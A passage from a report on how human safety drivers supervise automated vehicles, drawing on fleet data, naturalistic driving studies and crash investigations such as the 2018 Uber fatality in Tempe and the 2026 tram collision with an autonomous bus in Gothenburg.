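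## Recordings and fleet data from real roads

Cameras and vehicle logs can record over many months how people supervise automation on ordinary roads, but they seldom show which hazards a driver missed. Most of the evidence comes from cars, and much of it from owners and volunteers rather than paid safety drivers.

### Google's employee trial

In 2012 and 2013 Google let employees who had not worked on its self-driving system try it on freeways. The system drove the car within its lane, and the employee had to watch it constantly and take over if necessary, much as with a Level 2 system today. Employees first had two hours of training on what the system could and could not do. They knew that the system was experimental and that Google was monitoring them.

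The footage showed people using personal devices extensively and taking their hands off the wheel for long periods. *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework*, by Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues, reports that some had microsleeps and some slept at the wheel for extended periods. Every participant was clearly inattentive at some point during the trial.

Incautious behaviour appeared in 66 per cent of sessions longer than 30 minutes and in 11 per cent of those under 15 minutes. Some of this gap is inevitable, because a longer session gives people more time to do something incautious. But if the short sessions averaged ten minutes and the rate of incautious behaviour stayed constant, a session would have to last more than an hour and a half for the chance of such behaviour to reach 66 per cent. Unless the longer sessions were that long, people probably behaved worse as the drive went on, or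 those who made long trips were less careful to begin with.

The 66 per cent figure is a poor estimate for a safety driver on shift, because these employees were not professional safety drivers and had only two hours of training. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, now chooses safety drivers with good driving records, teaches them defensive driving and monitors them for drowsiness. Still, the trial shows that an explicit warning and a camera are not enough to keep people attentive.

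Waymo cites the trial as one reason it turned to Level 4 automation. It also developed a programme to manage fatigue among the people who still supervise its test cars.

### How often a takeover mattered in Phoenix

When a safety driver takes over, nobody can see what the vehicle would have done next. Waymo estimates this with counterfactual simulation, which replays the moments after a takeover as if it had not happened. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, applied the method to 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019 with trained safety drivers on board. It has four steps:

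1. Engineers give the driving software the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, along with the sensor recordings. They then simulate what the car would have done over the next few seconds, using the software version it was running at the time.
2. They check whether the simulated car would have occupied the same space as another road user, assuming that everyone else moved as they really did.
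3. If the positions overlap, they replace the other road user's recorded movement with a model of how a person would have braked or swerved.
4. If the two still touch, they estimate the severity of the contact from what the car hit, the speed and the angle.

The third step prevents false collisions. Suppose the car slows for a pedestrian near a crosswalk, and the safety driver sees that the pedestrian is not going to cross, takes over and speeds up again. In the simulation, the car keeps slowing. The driver behind had no reason to brake when the recording was made, so the recorded car runs into the back of the simulated one, although a real driver would probably have slowed down.

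The simulation produced no contact in more than 99.9 per cent of disengagements, but it did in 27. In two others, the car actually touched something after the driver took over, and the simulation suggested that the contact would have been moderately worse without the takeover. Schwall and colleagues count all 29 as simulated contacts, or about one per 210,000 miles.

To convert this to working hours, suppose the cars averaged 25 miles an hour, including stops. The speed limits on these roads went up to 45.

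| | Number in 6.1 million miles | Miles for each one | Hours for each one at 25 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagements of any kind | More than 27,000 | Fewer than 230 | About 9 or fewer |
| Simulated contacts | 29 | 210,000 | 8,400 |
| Simulated contacts severe enough to set off an airbag | 5 | 1.2 million | 49,000 |

The first row is calculated from the percentage. If 27 cases are less than 0.1 per cent of all disengagements, there must have been more than 27,000. A safety driver who supervises for 1,500 hours a year would prevent or soften a contact about once in five and a half years, and a contact severe enough to set off an airbag about once in 33 years. At an average of 15 miles an hour, both intervals would be two-thirds longer.

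The other takeovers were not necessarily mistakes. Many disengagements are routine, and a driver who takes over as a precaution cannot know whether the car would have handled the situation. Drivers get almost no feedback on the road about which takeovers were needed. In Mackworth's laboratory, giving people feedback on their results reduced the decline in their attention. Waymo adds disengagements to a library of scenarios for testing later software. A company could also give its drivers feedback by showing them the simulations of their own takeovers.

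In nearly all the real and simulated contacts, another road user had broken a rule or made some other error. In two of the five most severe simulated cases, something hid a car turning out of a driveway until the simulated Waymo could no longer stop in time. These cars were latent hazards, like the pedestrian behind the pillar, and the safety driver avoided a collision in both cases.

Waymo vehicles also had 19 real contacts with a safety driver on board. In most, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, often while the Waymo was stopped, and a safety driver watching the road ahead can do little to prevent that.

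### Limits of the simulated count

Waymo's own models of how other people respond are proprietary and give one fixed response to each situation, although a real driver might be looking at a phone at the critical moment. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some simulated collisions might not have happened on the road, and that some simulations that ended safely might have been collisions in reality. The results also describe 2019 software on roads around Phoenix and exclude heavy rain and dust storms. The 6.1 million miles driven are too few to estimate how often the most serious crashes would occur.

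The analysis starts from takeovers that happened, which is a larger gap for judging safety drivers. It does not count takeovers that came too late or caused harm, or occasions when a driver missed a problem and luck prevented a collision. It therefore estimates how often drivers were useful, but not how often they missed problems.

Useful takeovers may have become much rarer since 2015. Google's cars drove 424,331 miles in automated mode in California between September 2014 and November 2015. Google reported 69 occasions when the driver had to take over for safety, and in its simulations 13 of these would otherwise have ended in collisions, according to *Autonomous Vehicles* (Dixit, Chand and Nair, 2016). That is one such takeover per 33,000 miles, or about 1,300 hours at 25 miles an hour. The rate in Phoenix was about a sixth of this, but the roads, and perhaps the simulations, were different,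 so the comparison is only a rough guide to progress. Koopman and Osyk were concerned about this kind of change, arguing that supervision can get worse as failures become rarer.

In early 2020, Waymo was providing 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week around Phoenix, and only 5 to 10 per cent of them had nobody at the wheel. Its passenger service now runs without safety drivers in several places. Favaro and colleagues write that autonomous specialists, who work for a partner company, still supervise tests of new hardware or software and drive manually on some trips, for example to make maps. New software may fail more often than the software in Waymo's passenger service, so the Phoenix rate may not apply to the work these specialists do today.

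### Reaction times of test drivers

California requires companies that test automated cars on its public roads to report their disengagements. For a few years the reports also included the safety driver's reaction time. Three studies of these figures found average reaction times of 0.83 to 0.87 seconds, according to *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021). One of the studies compared its average with average braking reaction times of 1.13 seconds for car drivers and 0.60 seconds for motorcyclists.

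These times are much shorter than the average of almost three seconds in the takeover experiments that Zhang and de Winter's team combined. Some of the difference is probably real, because an attentive professional should respond faster than a volunteer who is reading or playing a game. However, California's definition measures the time from when the car alerts the driver to a failure until the driver assumes manual control, so these times don't show how long drivers take to notice and respond to a failure without an alert.

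Dixit and colleagues could use exact times from only two companies, because others reported only upper limits, such as "less than one second":

| | System failures | Average reaction time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 165 | 0.83 s | 0.53 s |
| Mercedes-Benz | 487 | 0.84 s | 0.90 s |

Three-quarters of these measurements came from Mercedes-Benz, whose cars disengaged 980 times per 1,000 miles, so its drivers had good reason to expect the next alert. Google's cars disengaged only about 1.1 times per 1,000 miles, yet its drivers responded just as fast on average. This is mildly reassuring about fairly rare alerts, although one every 900 miles is still frequent compared with the useful takeovers in Phoenix.

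The averages also don't show how slow some responses were. The standard deviation for Mercedes-Benz drivers was larger than their average of 0.84 seconds, and reaction times can't be negative, so some of these drivers must have taken much longer than the average.

Reaction times grew longer as the cars covered more miles. Dixit and colleagues attribute this to growing trust, but they did not measure trust. The mix of drivers or failures may also have changed.

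In months when the system disengaged more often per mile, drivers also chose to take over more often (a correlation of 0.73). Dixit and colleagues suggest that drivers may have lost trust after seeing the system fail, but immature software or harder roads would also increase both kinds of disengagement.

Disengagement rates are a poor measure of either the driver or the car. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites a study in which test drivers started 80 per cent of disengagements, either because a manoeuvre made them uncomfortable or as a precaution. Some drivers take over more readily than others. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that the rate can also fall because drivers come to trust the car, even if the car has not improved. Fewer takeovers may therefore reflect better software or less watchful drivers.

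Disengagement rates also depend heavily on what counts as a disengagement. California's definition covers only certain disengagements related to safety. Under that definition, Waymo reported 110 in 1.45 million miles in 2019, or one per 13,182 miles, according to *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*. In Phoenix that year, the rate for all disengagements was at least one per 230 miles.

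Researchers have also begun to study disengagements in automated shuttles. *Mixed-Effects Model to Assess the Effect of Disengagements on Speed* examines how they affect a shuttle's speed. This effect matters to passengers, but it cannot be used to tell whether the safety driver saw the hazard in time.

### Tesla drivers and "functional vigilance"

In 2019 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reached an encouraging conclusion about drivers using Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system. *MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study* (2017) describes the programme they drew on, which collects video, audio and vehicle data from everyday driving over long periods.

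*Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* reviewed 18,928 Autopilot disengagements and identified 8,729 "tricky situations", which could in theory have led to a crash. Several people judged each situation until they agreed on whether the driver had responded in time. They classed the driver as "functionally vigilant" in every case, meaning that drivers noticed critical signals and chose suitable moments to switch between driving and supervising.

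According to *MIT Study*, a post by Rei on the technology news site Slashdot, the drivers covered 323,384 miles, about a third of them with Autopilot on. In 90.6 per cent of tricky situations they acted before the problem arose, and in 4.5 per cent they responded promptly once it had. The remaining 4.9 per cent fell into another category, and none involved a slow or missed response.

The 4.5 per cent, about 390 cases, are the closest to what a safety driver faces when automation fails unexpectedly. The drivers failed in none of them, but even if the cases were a fair sample, their true failure rate could be almost 0.8 per cent. That would be far lower than on Volvo's test track, where 28 per cent of the drivers who had to avoid an obstacle themselves hit it.

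But the cases were probably not a fair sample. The researchers looked for tricky situations around disengagements, so they mostly examined moments when drivers acted, which biased the study towards finding that drivers respond. If a driver was looking at a phone when a hazard appeared and Autopilot coped, there may have been no disengagement to review. The data also contained no crashes.

The choice of drivers may also have helped. Some participants were Tesla owners recruited through flyers, social networks and online forums. Others borrowed cars from MIT after checks on their driving and criminal records, and received more training than an ordinary buyer. The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* argues that Tesla enthusiasts had a reason to behave well in a study of a product they admired. Edward Niedermeyer, who wrote the article, is a critic of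 Tesla and discloses a dispute with the lead researcher, Lex Fridman, but his objection about recruitment is sound.

The MIT researchers noted several limitations, including that vigilance might fade over longer periods and that drivers might have stayed alert because Autopilot was imperfect and they had learned where it failed.

### Distraction over a month of use

Later studies by MIT and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, examined what drivers did between takeovers. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) measured inattention as handling electronics or taking both hands off the wheel. Ten people borrowed cars for four weeks. At first, those who used Pilot Assist, Volvo's Level 2 system, behaved much as they did when driving manually. After a month, they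 were more than twice as likely to show signs of inattention with Pilot Assist as at the beginning, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*.

Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, reanalysed those ten drivers (group A) and added 19 more. Software updates changed Pilot Assist between the two groups. The table shows the share of time on highways and similar roads that drivers spent on distracting activities that used their eyes and hands, such as eating, grooming or using a phone.

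| | By hand, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| Group B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| Group C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

In the first fortnight, Groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it. But in the second fortnight, their distraction with Pilot Assist more than tripled. Group C was distracted for about a third of the time with Pilot Assist throughout the month.

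The increase in groups A and B is based on very little driving. In the second fortnight, group A used Pilot Assist for one hour and group B for about 36 minutes, so group B's 24.7 per cent represents about nine minutes of distraction. The increase was statistically significant in group B but not in group A. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that all three groups were distracted more often with Pilot Assist than without it, but groups A and B showed this only in the second fortnight.

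Group C's result is more substantial because its drivers used Pilot Assist for almost 26 hours. But they differed from the other groups: the researchers had recruited them for their highway mileage, their cars gave more insistent reminders to hold the wheel, and their training had emphasised the benefits of automation, while the earlier groups had heard more about its limits. The mileage or the training could explain why they were distracted from the start. The stronger reminders should, if anything, have made them more careful. Employers can easily change the training, and the result gives some support to spending more training time on where a system fails.

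*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) studied 14 people who had never used partial automation before borrowing a Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Autopilot monitored drivers' attention by sensing small turning forces on the steering wheel. If it sensed none, it showed a visual reminder, then added sounds, and finally slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

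The drivers triggered 3,858 alerts in 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, or about one every three miles. Between the first and fourth weeks, the rate of first reminders rose by 26 per cent and the rate of escalated alerts fell by 64 per cent. Drivers had learned how long they could ignore the alerts before they became unpleasant. In the seconds around first reminders, they spent more time with both hands off the wheel (up 33 percentage points), looking away from the road (up 9 points) and doing things unrelated to driving (up 9 points). By the fourth week, they took their hands off again about a second sooner after an alert ended.

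In about half of the first reminders with clear enough video, the driver already had a hand on the wheel. Drivers cleared 126 alerts with a knee or another part of the body. The reminders were therefore a poor measure of inattention, and clearing them was a poor measure of attention. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so a group average would be a poor description of the person who most needed supervision.

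Mueller and colleagues examined only the periods around alerts, so they can't say how attentive drivers were over whole trips. The drivers were also new to both the car and Autopilot. Still, they learned how to satisfy the sensor, which is a warning for bus operators. If a small movement is enough to satisfy an attention check, a safety driver could learn it over months of service and stop paying attention between checks.

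### Why the findings differ

The MIT team judged how drivers responded when Autopilot disengaged in a tricky situation. The IIHS studies measured where drivers looked and what they did with their hands. The findings can both be true, because the same driver might eat a sandwich on a clear stretch of highway and put it down before a difficult junction.

Other road studies found that drivers look away more under automation. Jalal Eddine and colleagues cite a study by Morando and others in which drivers looked at the road 76 per cent of the time when driving manually and 64 per cent with automation. In *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?* (2022), the odds of a long glance at the touchscreen were about 3.6 times as high when the car controlled both steering and speed. Drivers still adapted their glances to speed and bends in the road, which fits the idea that they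 choose when to look away.

Choosing when to take over works for hazards a driver can foresee, but not when a car stops braking for traffic on a clear road, which is when the company most needs a safety driver. Safety drivers also have less freedom to choose than Tesla owners. An owner who is wary of a junction can switch Autopilot off well in advance, but a safety driver often has to leave the automation on because the trip is meant to test it there.

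Differences between the samples also contribute to the different results. Many of MIT's drivers had chosen to buy a Tesla, and they supervised an early version of Autopilot that made mistakes often enough to keep them wary. The IIHS studies followed new users through their first month, when habits were still changing. For safety drivers, who supervise the same system for months or years, the signs of growing inattention deserve more weight than the perfect score. However, new users' behavior in the first month may not predict well how a trained employee behaves after a year.

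Attitudes also vary between systems. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) describes a survey in which 53 per cent of regular users of Cadillac's Super Cruise were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, compared with 42 per cent for Autopilot and 12 per cent for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Findings about one make of car may therefore not apply to another make or to buses.

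More recent accounts show that a system's mistakes can keep people wary. In *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), users of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which also requires supervision, told interviewers that they stayed ready to take over because the system had surprised them, sometimes at familiar intersections. One had to relearn what the car could and could not do after each software update. These are self-reports, with no recordings to check them against, but they suggest that a company should brief its safety drivers after every update, because what they have learned about the vehicle may no longer be true.

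### What happens after a takeover

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) has the largest recent set of recordings, with 16,446 clips from 364 drivers of cars with Level 2 systems. The clips cover the seconds before and after a takeover. For their main analysis, Wang and Zhou kept 6,206 takeovers in which the driver was following a lane or another car, and left out planned turns, lane changes and stops at lights.

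When drivers braked or steered, they began before the automation switched off in 65.6 per cent of cases. The median gap was only 0.08 seconds. Braking commonly switches these systems off, so the order of events partly reflects how the car works and may not show anticipation.

In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. Wang and Zhou measured the time to collision, which is how long the two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed. In 78.5 per cent of these cases, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the switch to manual control than in the five seconds before. In takeovers that involved braking, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch. The danger took a median of about two seconds to pass, but more than five seconds in roughly a quarter of cases.

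A reaction time of 0.83 seconds therefore measures only how soon the driver starts to respond. The driver still has to brake hard enough, and the gap keeps shrinking until the car has slowed to the speed of the vehicle ahead. A company that records only the time of each takeover will miss those in which the driver reacted promptly but braked too gently, or began too late to leave a safe margin.

Wang and Zhou also reviewed 749 of the more dangerous takeovers. In 323 of them, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. In about 30 per cent of these cases, the car's recorded data omitted the vehicle visible in the video, included it late or did not match it. The recordings do not show whether a sensor or another part of the system caused these discrepancies.

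Like the MIT data, these clips include only drivers who took over, so they don't show how often drivers should have taken over but did not. Many of the clips came from enthusiasts who had installed openpilot, an add-on driving system that also records trips. When the gap to a car ahead closed rapidly, the median peak deceleration was 3.3 metres per second squared, more than twice the gentle rate assumed earlier for a bus with standing passengers.

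## Crash investigations

After a crash, investigators can often establish where the safety driver was looking and what the automation was doing in the last few seconds. Fleet statistics rarely show both. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, a test car killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was looking down. In Gothenburg in May 2026, the safety driver was watching the road and had already begun to slow the bus when the system braked hard and a tram hit the bus from behind.

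### The last six seconds in Tempe

Just before 10 pm on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its experimental automated driving system hit Elaine Herzberg at 39 mph in Tempe and killed her. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, more than 100 metres from the nearest crosswalk. Hers is the first recorded death of a pedestrian in a collision with a self-driving car. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car and was unhurt.

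The National Transportation Safety Board, a US federal agency, investigates accidents to find their causes and does not assign legal blame. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) combines the car's data with video from a camera facing the driver.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Automated driving system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|---|
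| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detects Herzberg about 350 feet (107 m) ahead; the system classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other"; the predicted path is either standing still or travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Classifies her as a bicycle, still not in the car's path | Looking down |
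| 1.5 | 44 mph | Detects an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer round it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Predicts a collision and begins a one-second pause without braking | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | Switches off | Turns the steering wheel |
| 0.7 after impact | 37 mph | | Brakes |

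The sensors detected Herzberg early enough. But whenever the system reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. It was also not designed to account for jaywalkers.

Uber called the one-second pause "action suppression". Its engineers added it because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The pause applied whenever avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very abrupt change in braking. During the pause, in which a car at 43 mph travels 19 metres, the system checked the hazard. The driver was supposed to take over, but no sound or light alerted the driver that the pause had begun.

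If the car could still avoid the collision after the pause, it braked as hard as its limits allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, without braking hard to reduce the impact. Uber relied on the driver to brake harder in those cases.

The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency brakes, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the car could not prioritize conflicting braking commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with its system switched on. The automatic brakes came on 1.4 seconds before impact, preventing the collision in 17 variations and cutting the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in a good result.

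In the same simulation, the warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. A driver who looked up and braked hard about a second later would have begun slowing the vehicle at about the same time as the automatic brakes. An alarm might therefore have been enough even for a driver who was looking down.

### Could an attentive driver have stopped?

Tempe police later called the crash "entirely avoidable", although their chief had suggested the day after it that it was unavoidable. The video from the front of the car seemed to support the chief, since Herzberg appears in it only about two seconds before impact. But investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found that people could see much further than the camera. In a police test, an officer driving the same car could make out a colleague in dark clothing with a bicycle from 637 feet (194 m) away. The test was easy,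 because the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew that someone would be there.

The NTSB found that the driver would have had a clear view of Herzberg for at least the last 5.6 seconds before impact. At 45 mph, a driver who takes one second to react travels 20 metres before braking. Full braking on that road, which police put at 0.92 *g*, takes another 22 metres. The driver therefore had to start reacting about 2.1 seconds before impact, which left 3.5 seconds to spare. A driver who had glanced away for the two seconds that the Volpe Center allows could still have stopped, but looking away for five seconds used up the whole margin.

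The NTSB concludes that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. That seems right, but only if the driver also acted promptly. Uber expected its drivers to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not merely because the system had misclassified something. A driver who complied might have waited too long for the car to respond before intervening, as some drivers did on Volvo's test track.

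### Where the driver was looking

Vasquez looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for nearly 11 of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, or 34 per cent of the time. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of those looks lasted at least three seconds. According to streaming records, her account was playing a television show from 9:16 p.m. until 9:59, a minute after the crash.

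The NTSB attributes the crash mainly to this distraction, which it calls a typical effect of automation complacency. The vigilance decrement is a poor explanation, because the show started about three minutes before the car reached a public road, when the driver had not yet had time to tire of watching the road. She had already completed the same 11.2-mile loop 73 times in automated mode, and those trips may have convinced her that the car could manage without her. Nobody measured how much she trusted it, so complacency is inferred from her behavior. She may simply have been bored and confident that no one would check on her.

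Poor training, fatigue and drug use are weaker explanations. The safety driver had completed three weeks of training, and Uber's course included closed-track exercises with motorised dummies representing jaywalkers. Investigators found no evidence of fatigue, although she had made a round trip of more than 200 miles to see family before starting work at 7:30 p.m. that day. A police specialist who examined her at the scene saw no reason to test for drugs, and Uber did not test her either, although its policy required it.

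### How Uber supervised its drivers

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat at the wheel, and the other sat alongside and logged anything unusual on a laptop. After installing a tablet that simplified logging, Uber gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. Vasquez, who had started her training as a logger, began working alone on 25 October 2017, less than five months before the crash.

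According to an Uber spokesman, the second person had been there for data, not safety. The NTSB disagreed, concluding that removing that person took away a safeguard and gave the remaining driver more to do. The extra work can't have distracted Vasquez just before the crash, because she had last used the tablet about 19 minutes earlier. But the car lacked a second person watching the road, and a colleague in the next seat would probably also have discouraged her from watching television.

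The camera facing the driver could have partly replaced that colleague, but managers seldom watched the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 drivers who had broken the ban on phones. They dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although the disciplinary policy was to dismiss drivers who used a phone at the wheel. Uber therefore knew months before the crash that phone use was a recurring problem.

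Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings. No colleague had reported her, and in the last quarter of 2017 she earned a performance reward for professionalism, collaboration and initiative. None of these criteria required anyone to check whether she watched the road. A manager who looked at ten random moments from the crash trip would have had about a 98 per cent chance of seeing her looking down at least once, and on average would have seen it three or four times. If her earlier shifts were similar, a few minutes of video from them would have exposed the problem.

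Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two people in each car and a top speed of 25 mph. It removed the one-second pause and left Volvo's emergency brakes on. A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also cut the maximum time at the wheel from ten hours to four per shift and required a break after two.

### The driver, the company and the courts

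Vasquez told investigators that her own phone had been in her bag and that she had been dealing with the tablet just before the crash. But the tablet had shown nothing that needed a response, and video from before the trip shows her taking a phone out of a backpack and placing it in the console. The phone was out of the camera's view after that, so the video cannot prove what was on the screen at any given moment. Still, the streaming records and the direction of her gaze make her account hard to believe.

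In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the court sentenced her to three years' probation.

The NTSB also puts the driver first, naming her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. But it lists Uber's weak risk assessment, ineffective oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, and traces all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing causes it lists are Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. At the time, the state did not require companies to apply for permission to test with a person on board.

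The case against Vasquez is that she knew the rule and had been trained. She broke the rule for most of an hour, and looking up would probably have saved a life. Uber was testing software that it expected to fail, and it relied mainly on one person to guard against those failures. Its test unit had neither a separate safety division nor a formal safety plan. Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, put two people in its cars (Fortune, 2019). Uber acknowledged that it had underestimated how hard the work would be for its drivers, according to Streetsblog USA.

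Vasquez's conduct was more than a lapse, as her guilty plea reflects, but Uber's decisions matter more for preventing another crash. A second person in the car, a working alarm or routine video checks might each have prevented this one, and only Uber could provide them. If Uber had caught and dismissed Vasquez in February, the other 253 drivers at its Tempe centre would still have worked alone, with the same pause in the software and nobody routinely checking the video.

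### A tram hits a bus in Gothenburg

The Gothenburg bus was a Karsan e-ATAK with driving software from the company Adastec, and Vy operated it on a 2.6-kilometre route through the city centre. On 25 May 2026 it had been carrying passengers for about an hour when the tram hit it. Vy investigated, and Transportstyrelsen, the Swedish transport agency, released Vy's findings on 26 November. The Machine Record, an online register of incidents, summarises them:

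1. The bus was driving itself along Aschebergsgatan when an amphibious tour bus approached from the other direction. The safety driver pressed the brake lightly to reduce speed.
2. The tour bus passed close to the centre line. The automated system braked hard from 27 km/h and brought the bus to a halt in 2.84 seconds.
3. A tram was following about 12 metres behind at 28 km/h. Its driver could not stop, and it hit the back of the bus at about 22 km/h.

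On the day, a spokesman for the transport company Västtrafik said nobody had been hurt, RTÉ reported. Some passengers later went to an emergency department to be checked, but none had serious injuries.

The bus slowed by an average of 2.6 metres per second every second, which is harder than is comfortable for standing passengers. It also left the tram driver little room. The table compares this stop with a gentle one, assuming steady braking in both.

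| How the bus stops from 27 km/h | Distance the bus travels | Distance the tram has to stop in | Braking the tram needs if its driver reacts in 1 second | If its driver reacts in 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it did, in 2.84 seconds | 11 m | 23 m | 2.0 m/s² | 4.3 m/s² |
| Gently, in 5 seconds | 19 m | 31 m | 1.3 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² |

If the bus had stopped gently, a slow-reacting tram driver would have needed half as much braking. If it had only slowed down to let the tour bus pass, the tram would not have had to stop. The tram driver could not steer round the bus, and could not see from behind why it stopped.

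### What the Gothenburg driver could have prevented

Nothing in Vy's account suggests that the safety driver was inattentive. The driver saw the tour bus and pressed the pedal lightly to slow down before the system responded, but did not take over. Unlike the Connecticut buses, this one could still brake by itself after the driver pressed the pedal. For a moment the driver and the system were both slowing the bus, but only the system braked violently.

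Vy had already identified this kind of situation in its risk assessment, and the planned safeguard was for the safety driver to take control, according to magyarbusz.info's *Swedish Transport Authority Halts Gothenburg Autonomous Bus Project* (2026). Vy concluded that the driver had not applied this safeguard. If the driver had taken full control when the tour bus came into view and passed it more slowly, the hard stop would probably not have happened.

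The driver had to foresee how the software would respond to a wide vehicle near the centre line. An ordinary bus driver would see that the tour bus was going to pass safely and carry on, so the hazard was the automation's response. Hazard training like the Volpe Center's teaches drivers where other people may appear, but does not cover where the bus may overreact. An instruction to take over in "critical" situations is also hard to follow when the situation becomes critical only because the bus brakes. A rule for that street might work better, such as taking over whenever a large vehicle is approaching and a tram is close behind.

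Once the hard braking began, the driver could do very little. The driver had less than three seconds to notice it, decide that it was unnecessary and override it. This would also have required being sure that the system had not detected something real, and knowing that a tram was 12 metres behind. The driver could not control the tram's following distance, which Vy thinks was probably too short.

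According to Sustainable Bus' *Karsan autonomous bus involved in Gothenburg tram collision*, Karsan soon announced that the collision appeared unrelated to the automated driving system. The company later said that the system had worked as intended and that the tram had followed too closely. Vy agrees about the tram but adds that the bus's hard braking may have disrupted traffic. The system may well have had no engineering fault, but its braking still contributed to the collision, since even braking that meets the specification can surprise drivers behind the bus.

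Ålandstidningen's *Självkörande buss krockade* (2026) reported on 3 July that Transportstyrelsen had revoked the permit, partly because of the crash. During the approval process, the agency had already found weaknesses in how the bus behaved in certain situations and in the safety driver's ability to intervene. Vy and its partners had made changes, but the agency took the crash as proof that the risks remained. It treated the missed takeover as a flaw in the trial's safety arrangements, whereas the Arizona courts treated Vasquez's inattention as one person's offence.

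The trial had already moved once because the traffic on its first route was too complex for the technology. After the crash, project leader Per Nyrenius concluded that this was true of the whole city centre, Teknisk Ukeblad reported. The same type of bus may need no driver on some streets, as on parts of Vy's Stavanger route, while on others even a driver may not be able to give it enough help.

### Smaller collisions

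Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's cars had 37 other crashes and incidents in automated mode, according to the NTSB. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car, 25 times from behind and eight times along the side. In Waymo's Phoenix crashes, too, the other vehicle usually hit the test car. A safety driver can reduce the risk of such collisions only by checking the mirrors and slowing early.

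The Uber car hit something in only two of the 37 crashes. In one, it struck a bent bollard that leaned out of a bicycle lane into its path. A driver could see such an object but would find it hard to judge whether the car would miss it by a few centimetres.

In the other crash, an oncoming vehicle entered the Uber car's lane, and the safety driver took over, steered away and hit a parked car. So a driver can be attentive, respond in time and still have a collision. Hitting the parked car may even have been the right choice, since that is usually much better than a head-on crash, but in a simple tally of collisions it counts against the driver.

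The safety driver of a shuttle in Gothenburg may have had no chance to avoid a collision on 4 June 2021. The shuttle, a Navya Arma run by the transport company Keolis, was driving itself at about 16 km/h when a pickup reversed out of a parking space into its side. The pickup's tow hook made a hole in the bodywork by the rear door, according to The Machine Record's *A reversing pickup hit Keolis's Navya autonomous shuttle*, which draws on Keolis's report to the transport agency. The safety driver stopped the shuttle by hand, nobody was injured, and the pickup's driver accepted responsibility.

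A row of parked vehicles is a latent hazard, and reversing lights would have been a clue that one was about to back out. But the point of contact suggests that most of the shuttle had already passed the pickup. By then, braking could have kept the shuttle in the pickup's path for longer.

The cases differ in which part of the safety driver's job failed:

| | Attention | Anticipation | Mitigation | Means to intervene |
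|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | Failed: the driver looked down for five of the last six seconds | Impossible without looking | Far too late | Controls worked, but the alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact |
| Gothenburg bus, 2026 | No sign of failure | Partial: the driver foresaw the tour bus but perhaps not the system's response | Incomplete: light braking without a takeover | Available before the hard stop, of little use during it |
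| Uber car that hit a parked car | No sign of failure | Unknown | Avoided the oncoming vehicle but not the parked car | Worked |
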